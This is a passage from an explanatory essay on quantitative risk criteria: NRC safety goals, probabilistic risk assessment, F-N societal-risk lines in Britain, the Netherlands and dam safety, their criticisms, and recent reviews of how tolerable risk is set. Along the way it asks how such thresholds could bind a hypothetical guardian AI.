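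This makes 0.1 per cent a cautious choice, well inside the range the NRC might have defended. One per cent would also have been a small addition, and the Dutch government chose that figure when it based its limit for hazardous plants on the death rate of children. Nothing in the NRC's reasoning shows why the American figure should be ten times lower. Builders of a guardian AI who used the same method would also have to choose a fraction, and making it ten times larger or smaller could greatly change how much the guardian has to intervene.

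The comparison with other ways of generating electricity had even less influence on the final numbers. The advisory committee had derived a figure from coal deaths, but the NRC's two objectives refer only to ordinary accidents and cancers.

### How probabilistic risk assessment works

A risk of 5 in 10 million per year is too small to measure by counting accidents, so analysts estimate it with probabilistic risk assessment. This method combines the rates at which parts and people fail, which are high enough to observe. The analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, a fire or a power cut. For each one they draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system could work or fail.

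Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years on average. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps giving off heat, so the pumps that cool it still need electricity. Either of the plant's two diesel generators can supply enough. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core while the crew restores power. Suppose this backup fails 1 time in 10, and if it does, the core is damaged. In 1 of every 10 such accidents, the containment also fails early and releases a large amount of radioactive material.

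The analysts still need the chance that both generators fail. They find it with a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. If each generator fails to start 1 time in 50, and the two failures are independent, both will fail 1 time in 2,500, or 4 times in 10,000. But a flood or a bad batch of fuel could disable both at once. If that happens 6 times in 10,000, the total is 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000.

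The analysts then multiply the probabilities along each path through the event tree:

| After the plant loses outside power | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.05 × 0.999 | about 5 × 10<sup>-2</sup> | No core damage |
| Both generators fail, but the backup works | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.9 | 4.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | No core damage |
| The backup fails too, but the containment holds | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 4.5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | Core damage |
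| The backup and the containment both fail | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | Core damage and a large early release |

Adding the last two rows gives a core damage frequency of 5 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, or 1 in 200,000 per year, from power cuts alone. The analysts do the same for every other starting event and add up the results. To estimate deaths, they also model how much radioactive material escapes, where the wind carries it, and how quickly people leave. If a large early release gives the average person within a mile a 1 in 50 chance of prompt death, power cuts add 1 in 100 million to that person's yearly risk.

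The result can be wrong if the tree leaves out a way the plant could fail. If the analysts in this example had forgotten that a flood could disable both generators, they would have put the core damage frequency at 2 in a million instead of 5 in a million. The advisory committee warned in 1987 that no assessment can be complete, and that analysts understand some of the physics imperfectly. It also noted that the calculations mostly reflect a plant's design, although safety depends just as much on how well people run it. The committee wanted a separate objective for the quality of operation. The NRC agreed that this was a major source of uncertainty, but didn't think anyone could quantify it in the same way. The Fukushima accident in 2011 gave critics further reason to doubt such estimates.

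When the frequency is uncertain, the NRC uses the mean of the possible values. If analysts think that 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are equally likely to be right, the mean is about 1 in 20,000, which is about half the worse value and 50 times the better one. Using the mean gives some protection against optimistic guesses, but only if the analysts have included the worse possibility.

### From deaths to damaged cores

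The health objectives are awkward to apply because estimates of deaths depend on local weather, population and evacuation. The NRC therefore looked for simpler substitutes. Its 1986 statement had suggested that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but hadn't defined "large".

The NRC staff spent several years trying to define a large release. They considered including any release that could cause at least one prompt death outside the plant. In 1993 they concluded that, under this definition, a frequency limit of 1 in a million per year would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, because a release just big enough to kill one person gives most people nearby only a small chance of dying. The NRC let the staff abandon the attempt.

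It relied instead on two figures that the advisory committee had recommended. Core damage should occur no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the containment should fail in no more than 1 in 10 of those cases. Multiplying the two gives once in 100,000 reactor-years, which became the usual benchmark for large early release frequency, or how often major releases occur before people nearby can escape.

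Suppose a plant exactly meets both benchmarks. It also meets the prompt-death objective if a large early release would kill, on average, no more than 1 in 20 people within a mile, since 10<sup>-5</sup> × 1/20 = 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. It meets the cancer objective if an average core damage accident would give people within 10 miles no more than a 1 in 50 chance of fatal cancer, since 10<sup>-4</sup> × 1/50 = 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. Whether these conditions hold depends on the site and the reactor, so the benchmarks are useful substitutes for the health objectives but don't guarantee that a plant meets them.

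A separate figure for core damage also prevents an owner from relying on one excellent barrier to make up for a poor one. This approach, which engineers call defence in depth, helps when the assessment is wrong, because a mistake about the cooling system need not carry over to the containment.

The chance of an accident somewhere in the industry grows with the number of reactors. The aim of the 1986 statement was "reasonable assurance" that a severe core damage accident would not happen at any American plant. But if 100 reactors each have a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the country can expect an average of one such accident per century, and has about a 1 in 3 chance of at least one in 40 years.

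### Why the NRC calls them goals and not limits

A plant must have adequate protection to operate legally, but it doesn't have to meet the safety goals. The NRC presumes that a plant has adequate protection if it complies with the regulations. If a new hazard comes to light, the agency can order the owner to do more than the regulations require. It decides what protection is adequate case by case, for each plant and site, and has declined to define it by a number.

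The safety goals are mainly for judging the regulations. In 1989 the advisory committee argued that the NRC should check whether plants licensed under its rules meet the goals as a class. If they don't, the rules may be too weak. An individual plant must still follow every rule even if it meets the goals.

The NRC treats the health objectives as goals rather than licensing standards mainly because risk estimates are uncertain. In 1990 it reported that the plants it had sampled did better than the objectives required, but it still considered the estimates too uncertain to use for licensing. For example, estimates of 4 in 10 million and 6 in 10 million fall on opposite sides of the objective for prompt deaths, but the difference is far too small to tell with confidence which plant is safer. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a revision proposed by the agency's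 most senior staff official, calls the objectives "aiming points or numerical benchmarks" and states that the NRC is "discussing acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths".

Travers proposed stating that the goals guide the staff on "how far to go when proposing safety enhancements". The NRC's backfit rule lets it require an improvement beyond adequate protection at an existing plant only if the improvement would substantially increase safety at a justified cost. The staff's guidelines treat a cut in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 as clearly substantial. Suppose a new pump would reduce a plant's core damage frequency from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. That cut of 2 in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, so the staff would go on to compare cost and benefit. At a plant whose frequency is already 1 in 100,000, no improvement could cut it by more than 1 in 100,000, so the staff would find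 it much harder to justify asking for one.

This comes close to what a guardian AI would need, since the case for further intervention weakens as the remaining risk falls. But NRC managers can depart from the guidelines, and the safety goals don't forbid anyone from making a plant safer. A guardian AI's threshold would have to be binding, because its purpose is to restrain the AI.

The goals also have gaps that would matter to a guardian. They exclude sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring its risk, but deliberate attacks are among the main dangers a guardian would have to prevent. They also count deaths but not ruined land or lost property, so an accident that forced a city's residents to leave permanently without killing anyone would not count against either health objective.

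### Where the goals stand now

Many other countries use similar figures. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, surveyed regulators and operators in the late 2000s. Most of those with a figure for core damage frequency used about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for existing plants and 1 in 100,000 for new ones. They agreed much less about large releases, which they defined in different ways. The legal force of the numbers also varied, from strict limits to rough targets.

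In 2003, before the Fukushima accident, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission proposed that nuclear accidents should expose a plant's neighbours to a yearly risk of death of no more than about 1 in a million, but the proposal remained interim. In 2013 the country's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, accepted the earlier work as a basis for discussion and added a goal for contamination. An accident that releases more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, roughly a hundredth of the amount released at Fukushima, should happen no more than about once in a million reactor-years. Caesium-137 stays in the soil for decades, so this goal covers some of the damage to land that the American objectives omit.

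President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and license reactors faster. According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*, the agency had nine months to propose revised rules and 18 months to complete them. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the largest package, 553 pages of proposed changes issued in July 2026. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the package would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". He hoped to have a final version ready for review around the end of the year.

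The agency had already approved Part 53 in March 2026, giving developers of new reactors an alternative to the older licensing rules. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that Part 53 gives probabilistic risk assessment a central role in classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies. Applicants propose their own risk measures and target levels, which can differ from the 1986 numbers. The executive order had told the NRC to reconsider the principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The final text omits the term and drops a proposed requirement to apply the principle to the public's doses from radioactive discharges, though the general radiation standards still apply.

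Critics fear that faster licensing will weaken safety, and the NRC received objections on these grounds to a rule, completed in autumn 2026, that lets applicants reuse test data from military and Department of Energy reactors. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency will still review each application independently and says its safety requirements haven't changed. But the agency has lost many experienced staff, and a regulator that lets applicants propose their own risk measures needs people who can find what an assessment has left out. In November, the NRC narrowed the role of the advisory committee that had drafted the first set of goals, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

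## How are accidents that kill many people at once judged?

An individual risk limit applies equally to one accident that kills 1,000 people and to 1,000 accidents that kill one each, as long as each person's yearly chance of death is the same. *Risk Criteria*, by the safety consultant Lewis (2007), describes two hazardous sites with the same individual risk, although one has many more neighbours and could kill more people. Regulators therefore test societal risk separately, usually with an F-N criterion, a line on a graph that gives the highest tolerated yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people.

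### Farmer's curve

F-N criteria developed from F. R. Farmer's 1967 proposal to limit the frequency of a reactor accident according to how much radioactive iodine it would release. He drew the limit as a line with a slope of -1.5 on a graph of frequency against release size, using logarithmic scales for both. A release ten times larger therefore had to be about 32 times rarer. Farmer also suggested that a reactor should cause fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per year on average.

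Later British papers changed the slope to -1, so that a release ten times larger had to be only ten times rarer. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk that any individual would face from a reactor that kept to Farmer's line, and suggested that this risk would be negligible.

Farmer's line limited releases from the reactor, but the same release would kill more people near a city than on an empty coast. In the late 1970s G. H. Kinchin, who worked for the same organisation as Farmer, proposed limits on the number of deaths instead. He wanted the risk of early deaths from all British reactors to be roughly comparable with the risk from meteorites, so he assumed 100 reactors and allotted each a hundredth of that risk. For deaths that came years after the accident, he allowed a frequency 30 times higher.

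### How to build and read an F-N curve

An F-N curve shows the risk from a particular plant, and the criterion is a line that the curve must not cross. Suppose engineers find three accidents that could happen at a chemical plant. They list them in order of size and add up the frequencies, starting with the deadliest:

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | Frequency of accidents at least as deadly (F) |
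|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 111 in 100,000 |
| Explosion | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 100,000 |
| Toxic gas cloud | 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Only the gas cloud could kill more than 20 people, so F is 1 in 100,000 for every N from 21 to 200. The explosion and the gas cloud could both kill more than five, so F is 11 in 100,000 for N from 6 to 20. On the graph these values form a staircase that descends to the right and ends at 200 deaths. The plant meets the criterion if the whole staircase lies on or below the line. The engineers need to check only the outer corner of each step, at 5, 20 and 200 deaths.

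Adding up the frequencies means an engineer can't lower F by splitting the gas cloud into ten slightly different clouds, each with a tenth of the frequency. Each cloud might look rare enough on its own, but F would still be 1 in 100,000.

Lewis describes charts with two such lines, which mark off the same three regions as the limits for individual risk.

### The British and Dutch lines

The main British criterion sets one limit, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed in 2001. An accident that kills 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE applies the limit to a "single major industrial activity", which may be a whole chemical site, a pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to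 nearby residents just tolerable after Parliament had discussed reports on it and some improvements had been made. The Health and Safety Commission's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances later endorsed the limit for transporting hazardous materials.

To apply the criterion to other numbers of deaths, analysts have to draw a line through this point, and they need to choose its slope. With a slope of -1, F × N is the same everywhere on the line. Since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the line is

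F = 0.01 ÷ N.

The Dutch criterion for hazardous plants starts at 10 deaths and has a slope of -2:

F = 0.001 ÷ N<sup>2</sup>.

| Deaths (N or more) | British line, if its slope is -1 | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The chemical plant in the example passes the British test easily. At 200 deaths, the British line allows a frequency of 1 in 20,000 per year, and the gas cloud's frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year. The Dutch line allows only 1 in 40 million, so the gas cloud is 400 times too frequent. For N deaths, the British limit is always 10 × N times the Dutch one, so if both lines were extended to the whole human population, they would differ by a factor of about 80 billion.

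Lewis found that national limits for societal risk differed by a factor of more than 100, whereas the main limits for individual risk are much the same around the world. He thought the Dutch line was so restrictive that its merits were questionable. But Dutch officials can depart from it. NIPV's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de omgevingswet* explains that Dutch law sets only an "orientation value" for what it calls group risk, not a hard limit. Regulators may find it easier to adopt a very strict figure if plants that exceed it don't have to close.

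The Environment Act, in force since January 2024, has changed the Dutch rules. It adds "attention areas" around hazards, where local authorities decide whether new buildings need extra protection against fire or explosion. Den Breejen (2025) reports in *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes* that authorities often consider the level of group risk when they make this decision, and questions whether that makes sense.

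### The nuclear criterion for 100 deaths

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a criterion for accidents at nuclear sites that kill 100 or more people. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) gives two figures for the total frequency of such accidents at a site. The upper figure, the "basic safety level", is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the lower, the "regulatory focus level", is 1 in 10 million per year. Both cover deaths on and off the site, including cancer deaths years later and far away.

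The upper figure is ten times stricter than the British line for other industries, and the lower one matches the Dutch line at 100 deaths. An old plant that exceeds the upper figure may continue to run if its owner shows that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Otherwise ONR would consider shutting it down.

ONR used to call the lower figure an "objective". In its consultation document, ONR (2026) explains that the new name is meant to make clear that operators don't have to aim for it. The draft changes several radiation dose limits but leaves both societal risk figures unchanged. The consultation closed in September 2026, and ONR plans to publish the final version by the end of the year. It intends to update the risk framework again after a government expert panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

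The regulatory focus level resembles a guardian threshold in that it restrains the regulator. If a plant's risk is below that level and the estimate is credible, ONR tells its inspectors not to seek further improvements, even if some are technically possible. The operator still has a legal duty to make any that are reasonably practicable. A guardian AI would similarly stop intervening once the risk fell below its threshold, and leave people free to reduce what remained. But like the American safety goals, ONR's figure has no legal force.

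### What the slope means

The slope of an F-N line determines how much rarer a larger accident has to be. *Safety Standards*, part of a textbook from the Dutch university TU Delft, calls a line with a slope of -1 "risk neutral" and one with a slope of -2 "risk averse". The usual reason for the steeper slope is that the public minds 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 separate deaths on the roads.

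On the British line, an accident that kills 1,000 people must be 100 times rarer than one that kills 10. At its highest tolerated frequency, either accident would cause an average of 0.01 deaths per year. On the Dutch line, the larger accident must be 10,000 times rarer. The smaller accident may then cause an average of 1 death in 10,000 years, but the larger one only 1 death in a million years, so the Dutch line gives each death in the larger accident 100 times the weight of a death in the smaller one.

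The engineer Niels Peter Høj converts these weights into money to show how extreme they can become. His lecture slides, *F-N Criterion lines*, start from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing one death when a person dies alone. With a slope of -2, preventing each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people would be worth 7 billion francs, and preventing the whole accident would be worth 7 trillion. With a slope of -3, the accident would count as a loss of 7,000 trillion francs. Høj puts the world's yearly output at less than 100 trillion.

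A large accident may well be worse than the same number of separate deaths. It can overwhelm hospitals, empty a town, or destroy an industry that people depend on. Høj recommends estimating these indirect losses for each case instead of representing them with a slope. His advice is sound for chemical plants, where analysts can study past accidents, but it is harder to follow for an accident much larger than any that has happened.

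### Dams that could kill more than 1,000 people

The failure of a large dam above a city could kill thousands of people, which a chemical explosion rarely does. Dam engineers have nevertheless borrowed the criteria used for chemical and nuclear plants. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in a hydropower journal, F-N charts are the most widely used criteria among authorities that explicitly consider risk in decisions about dams. The US Bureau of Reclamation instead uses f-N charts, with a small f, which plot the frequency of each possible failure rather than adding the frequencies up.

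HSE itself warned that the Canvey Island criterion might not be valid for a burst dam. Hartford works for BC Hydro, the Canadian power company that introduced HSE's framework to dam safety in 1993. In *Tolerability of risk and ALARP*, he reports that John Rimington, who led the team that designed the framework, told him it assumes a "malleable" risk, one that the duty-holder can keep reducing as technology improves. The framework is less suited to fixed structures that last a long time and cost a great deal to strengthen, such as dams.

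Dam-safety guidelines stop lowering the limit on the chance of failure above a certain number of deaths. In Australia's 2003 guidelines, the limit for existing dams falls to 1 in 100,000 per year at 100 deaths and stays there for any larger number, because engineers couldn't credibly promise a lower chance of failure. If the limit had kept falling at the same slope, it would be 1 in 10 million for 10,000 deaths. Holding it level is the opposite of aversion to large accidents, since it lets a dam that could kill 10,000 people cause 100 times as many deaths per year, on average, as one that could kill 100.

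The US Army Corps of Engineers' 2014 rules for dams set a limit on tolerable risk that reaches 1 in a million per year at 1,000 deaths. If a dam could kill more people than that, a frequency below 1 in a million isn't enough, and officials have to review the dam's benefits and risks and decide whether the risk is justified. So the Corps relies on human judgement for the largest losses it considers, and these are still far smaller than any catastrophe a guardian AI would exist to prevent.

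### How F-N lines can contradict themselves

The best-known criticism of these lines is Evans and Verlander's *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997), which argues that F-N criteria are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Both problems arise because the test depends only on the point where a plant's curve comes closest to the line, or exceeds it by the largest factor.

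Høj shows how much this can hide. On a line of F = 0.01 ÷ N, a plant with only one possible accident can cause at most 0.01 deaths per year on average. Another plant might have accidents of every size, from 1 death to 1,000, with a curve that touches the line all the way along. Its average is the sum of F over every value of N:

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075 deaths per year.

The second plant kills 7.5 times as many people on average, but both plants only just meet the criterion. If the first plant's accident became 10 per cent more frequent, that plant would fail and the deadlier one would still pass.

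The inconsistency appears when two systems are combined. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) uses a line of F = 1 ÷ N, which is far too lenient for real plants but keeps the arithmetic simple. One system has an accident that kills 10 people and happens 0.1 times a year, and another has an accident that kills 100 and happens 0.01 times a year. Each is exactly at its limit. If a regulator considers them together, the limit should be twice as high, because it covers two systems. Accidents that kill 10 or more happen 0.11 times a year, and the combined limit at 10 deaths is 0.2. The pair therefore reaches only 55 per cent of its limit, though neither system has become safer.

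If both accidents in the same example became 50 per cent more frequent, each system would be intolerable by itself, but together they would reach 82.5 per cent of the combined limit. A company could therefore make both tolerable by registering them as one system.

Adding the same hazard to two options can also reverse their ranking under an F-N line. Suppose a town must choose between two plants, and scores each by the highest percentage of the limit F = 0.01 ÷ N that its curve reaches. Plant A could have an accident that kills 10 people, with a frequency of 9 in 10,000 per year, which is 90 per cent of the limit. Plant B could have one that kills 100, with a frequency of 8 in 100,000 per year, which is 80 per cent of the limit, so B looks better. But whichever plant the town chooses will share a site with a storage tank that could also kill 100 people, with a frequency of 5 in 100,000 per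 year. Including the tank raises A's score to 95 per cent and B's to 130 per cent, so A now looks better and B is intolerable.

### Expected disutility

Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule that minimises expected disutility, or average harm. The regulator first decides how bad an accident that kills n people is, and writes this as a number, u(n). The analysts multiply each accident's frequency by its u(n) and add up the results:

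expected disutility = f<sub>1</sub> × u(n<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub> × u(n<sub>2</sub>) + …

If u(n) = n, the sum is the average number of deaths per year. A regulator who thinks large accidents are especially bad can make u(n) grow faster than n. Either way, the sum includes every accident, and adding the same hazard to two options raises both totals equally. In the town's choice, with u(n) = n, A scores 0.009 and B scores 0.008. The tank adds 0.005 to each, so B still has the lower total. Two plants that are each at their limit remain exactly at the limit when a regulator combines them.

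HSE conceded in 2001 that F-N lines had drawbacks, but found them helpful "in the absence of much else", partly because they allow industrial accidents to be compared with natural disasters. Lewis defends them by pointing out that an average number of deaths conceals how often accidents of different sizes would happen. Using an average also tends to favour whichever design needs the fewest workers. He thinks there is little to gain from a limit on average deaths, and knows of no organisation that has one.

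A regulator who adopted expected disutility would also have to agree on u(n). HSE noted that comparing accidents may require weighing a child's death against an elderly person's, or a death from cancer against a sudden one, and that there are no generally agreed values for these weights. An F-N line doesn't avoid this difficulty, because anyone who draws one with a slope of -2 has already decided that large accidents deserve much more weight, without having to say how much more.

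The defence is stronger when people use the line only as a warning. Lewis describes a company that believes it might not survive if accidents killing 10 or more people happened more than once in 10 years across all its sites, or accidents killing 100 or more happened more than once in 300 years. The line through these two points has a slope of about -1.5. If the company has 30 sites, it can allow each a thirtieth of the total frequency. A site that exceeds its share doesn't have to close, but senior managers must examine it before they let it continue. They can look at the whole curve, check whether someone has combined two sites to get a better result, and overrule the line. A guardian AI that had to stop as soon as a curve fell below the line would have no such review, and its result could depend on whether it counted engineered pandemics and nuclear war as one hazard or two.

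## Who decides how much industrial risk is tolerable?

Regulators couldn't settle some of the choices behind the industrial criteria by calculation. The NRC might have chosen 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, and HSE might have allowed a plant's neighbours a fifth of the workers' maximum risk instead of a tenth. Regulators can infer what risks people tolerate from those they already take, or ask them. Lawmakers can instead leave the choice to an authorised body that has to give its reasons.

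### Inferring tolerance from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, who later proposed safety goals for American reactors, assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities through trial and error. He reasoned that statistics on deaths and spending would then show what that balance was. Economists call preferences inferred in this way "revealed preferences".

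Starr measured risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure, and benefit by what the average participant spent on an activity or earned from it. For similar benefits, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose, such as hunting or skiing, than from those they didn't choose, such as the use of electric power. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people could accept about eight times the risk from an activity that was twice as valuable.

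Many of the voluntary risks were close to the average risk of dying from disease, about one in a million per hour. Starr suggested that people use the disease risk as a yardstick. An involuntary risk 1,000 times smaller, faced every hour of the year, comes to about 1 in 100,000 per year. Michael Barnes later wanted Britain to adopt the same figure as its limit on risk to the public, though he didn't take it from Starr.

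The main objection is that people can live with a risk without accepting it. People who took up smoking in the 1930s didn't know how likely it was to kill them, and a roofer may have no safer job to go to. The method also turns past practice into a standard, so if employers have been careless for decades, their carelessness counts as evidence of what workers tolerate. HSE's limit for workers has this weakness because HSE based it on the most dangerous ordinary jobs. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that his results depended heavily on how he had handled the data.

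### Asking people

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested the alternative in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. Participants rated the risks or the benefits of each. They also judged whether its risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it should be. Such answers are called "expressed preferences".

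The participants thought most current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. They also saw little connection between how risky an activity was and how much good it did. But they agreed with Starr about what ought to matter. They were willing to accept more risk from more beneficial activities and, for a given benefit, more risk if it was voluntary, familiar and under the control of the person exposed to it.

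Seventy-six members of one organisation can't represent a country, though a larger survey could fix that. A more serious objection is that answers depend on how the question is worded. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a 1 in 3 chance of saving everyone, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. When another group saw the same programmes described as 400 certain deaths or a 2 in 3 chance of 600 deaths, only 22 per cent did. A regulator who relied on such a poll could get either policy by choosing the wording.

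Fischhoff and colleagues later argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that the question of how much risk is acceptable is incomplete, because people choose between options, not levels of risk. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 may be worth accepting if the only alternative is a dirtier power station, but not if a cheap valve would remove it. On this view, no number is acceptable in every situation, so someone has to compare the options in each case.

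### Leaving it to an authorised body

A regulator or parliament can use both kinds of evidence and then answer for its decision. For example, HSE compared its risk limits with everyday dangers and adopted a price for preventing a death that reflects how much people would pay for safety.

Members of such a body may substitute their own values for the public's. In *Fallacies of Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a "technocratic fallacy", the inference that scientists should decide whether something is acceptable because assessing its danger is a scientific matter. A physicist can estimate how much radiation will reach the nearest house, but that doesn't qualify her to decide whether the family inside should have to accept it. Politicians have a better claim to make that judgement, but they may be biased by wanting the plant built.

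### Sizewell B and the Dutch limits

The Sizewell B inquiry shows how public argument can force a regulator to give reasons. The Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build Britain's first pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast. The inquiry sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985, and objectors could cross-examine the Board's experts. The contest was unequal because the Board could spend its customers' money on lawyers and engineers, while the government refused to fund the objectors.

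Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the station go ahead. But he thought that public opinion should underlie any judgement of risk, and that people had too little information to understand how regulators made theirs, so he asked HSE for guidelines on tolerable risk. The government approved the station in March 1987, a year before HSE published the guidelines, so they had no influence on that decision. They mattered at the next inquiry, after which HSE had to publish which of Barnes's proposals it rejected and why.

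The Dutch government set out risk limits in an environmental programme in the mid-1980s and again in *Omgaan met risico's* ("Dealing with risks"), a policy document it presented to parliament in 1989 with its national environmental plan. Parliament accepted the limits. The document also defined a negligible risk level of 1 in 100 million per year, a hundredth of the limit for individuals, but the government later abandoned that level.

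The Dutch limit on risk to individuals became legally binding in 2004, four years after an explosion at a fireworks depot in Enschede killed 23 people and destroyed a neighbourhood. Since then, Dutch residents have been able to go to court if a council allows new homes where the yearly risk from a plant exceeds 1 in a million. British residents can't rely on HSE's boundaries in the same way, because they are only guidelines. But HSE can depart from a guideline that makes no sense in a particular case, while Dutch officials would have to change the law.

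### The Nuclear Regulatory Review

Britain is now arguing about whether its regulators should have made these choices at all. In early 2025 the government asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation, which published 47 recommendations that November. In the taskforce's report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) describes Britain as the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and blames a culture of extreme caution among companies, regulators and ministers.

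Fingleton's case for putting the government in charge starts from the idea that people tolerate a risk for the sake of a benefit. One reactor at Hinkley Point C, the station under construction in Somerset, should produce about 12 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would prevent about 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions if it replaced gas. Regulators can't consider this benefit when they decide whether a particular plant needs another safety system, but the government can when it defines tolerable risk for the whole sector. HSE accepted in its 2001 framework that ministers could properly consider such matters. In Fingleton's view, ministers never clearly defined tolerable risk, so regulators had to supply their own definition.

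His main example is the radiation dose below which ONR's inspectors stop asking for improvements. ONR starts from HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million per year. It then applies the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every extra unit of radiation adds the same amount of risk, however small the dose. The model gives a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, so the dose that corresponds to 1 in a million is

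10<sup>-6</sup> ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. The legal limit for public exposure is 1 millisievert. Fingleton concludes that 0.02 millisieverts is far below what people would find unacceptable. He adds that regulators lowered their dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though their estimates of the danger had hardly changed. This has the same flaw as Starr's method because it based the standard on what the industry had already achieved, though here that made the standard stricter.

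Defenders of the figure replied that it was only a guide for inspectors on when to stop. Fingleton answers that companies and inspectors treated it as a target, partly because ONR called it an "objective". He also says some companies added precautions because they thought it would be easier than arguing with the regulator. The designers of one reactor added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit, then under the same model the filters would lower the risk to someone receiving the whole reduction by about 1 in 200 million per year. In another dispute over the same design, inspectors questioned how high a crane would lift spent fuel, and one proposed solution needed a 230-metre ramp structure. ONR eventually accepted the original design.

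These cases suggest that a threshold can fail to stop anyone even when the regulator means it to, but they don't show how often this happens. Fingleton doesn't cite the evidence behind his case studies, because he wanted people in the industry to speak openly, so outsiders can't easily check them or judge whether they are typical.

### The attack on gross disproportion

Fingleton also wants to drop the gross disproportion test. He points out that the courts haven't applied it consistently. In a Supreme Court case, Lord Mance called the phrase "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", and lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding.

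Fingleton proposes asking simply whether a precaution is proportionate. The answer would depend on the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could harm, the cost and difficulty of the precaution, and whether the precaution might prevent "a desirable activity from taking place". This could change many decisions. The chemical plant owner in the earlier example had to install a £60,000 shut-off system with a benefit worth £9,000, but under Fingleton's test he could probably refuse.

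The Review calls Britain an outlier because other countries don't use gross disproportion. That may be true of nuclear regulation, but Australia's workplace safety law uses the same words. The international principle that the Review prefers, keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable", also doesn't specify how far a company's spending should exceed the benefit.

The most far-reaching proposal is for ministers to direct regulators to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level, the lower boundary of the tolerable region, as already ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". The duty to take precautions currently continues below that level, but the direction would normally end it there, making the boundary much more like a guardian threshold.

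### What the government did with the Review

The Chancellor accepted all 47 recommendations in principle in the November 2025 Budget. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published on 13 March, set out plans to implement them that were more cautious than Fingleton in two places.

Ministers promised an independent expert panel to clarify how the nuclear sector should apply the terms "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable", rather than defining tolerable risk themselves. The panel may not reconsider HSE's framework, the legal dose limits or the linear no-threshold model. Regulators would then "consider and implement as appropriate" the panel's conclusions, and the government would step in only if the result fell short of what the Review intended.

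Second, the government said it would define gross disproportion in legislation, whereas Fingleton had wanted to replace it. It planned to consult by summer 2026 and finish by the end of the year. In a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), the government promised that the change wouldn't reduce protection for workers or the public.

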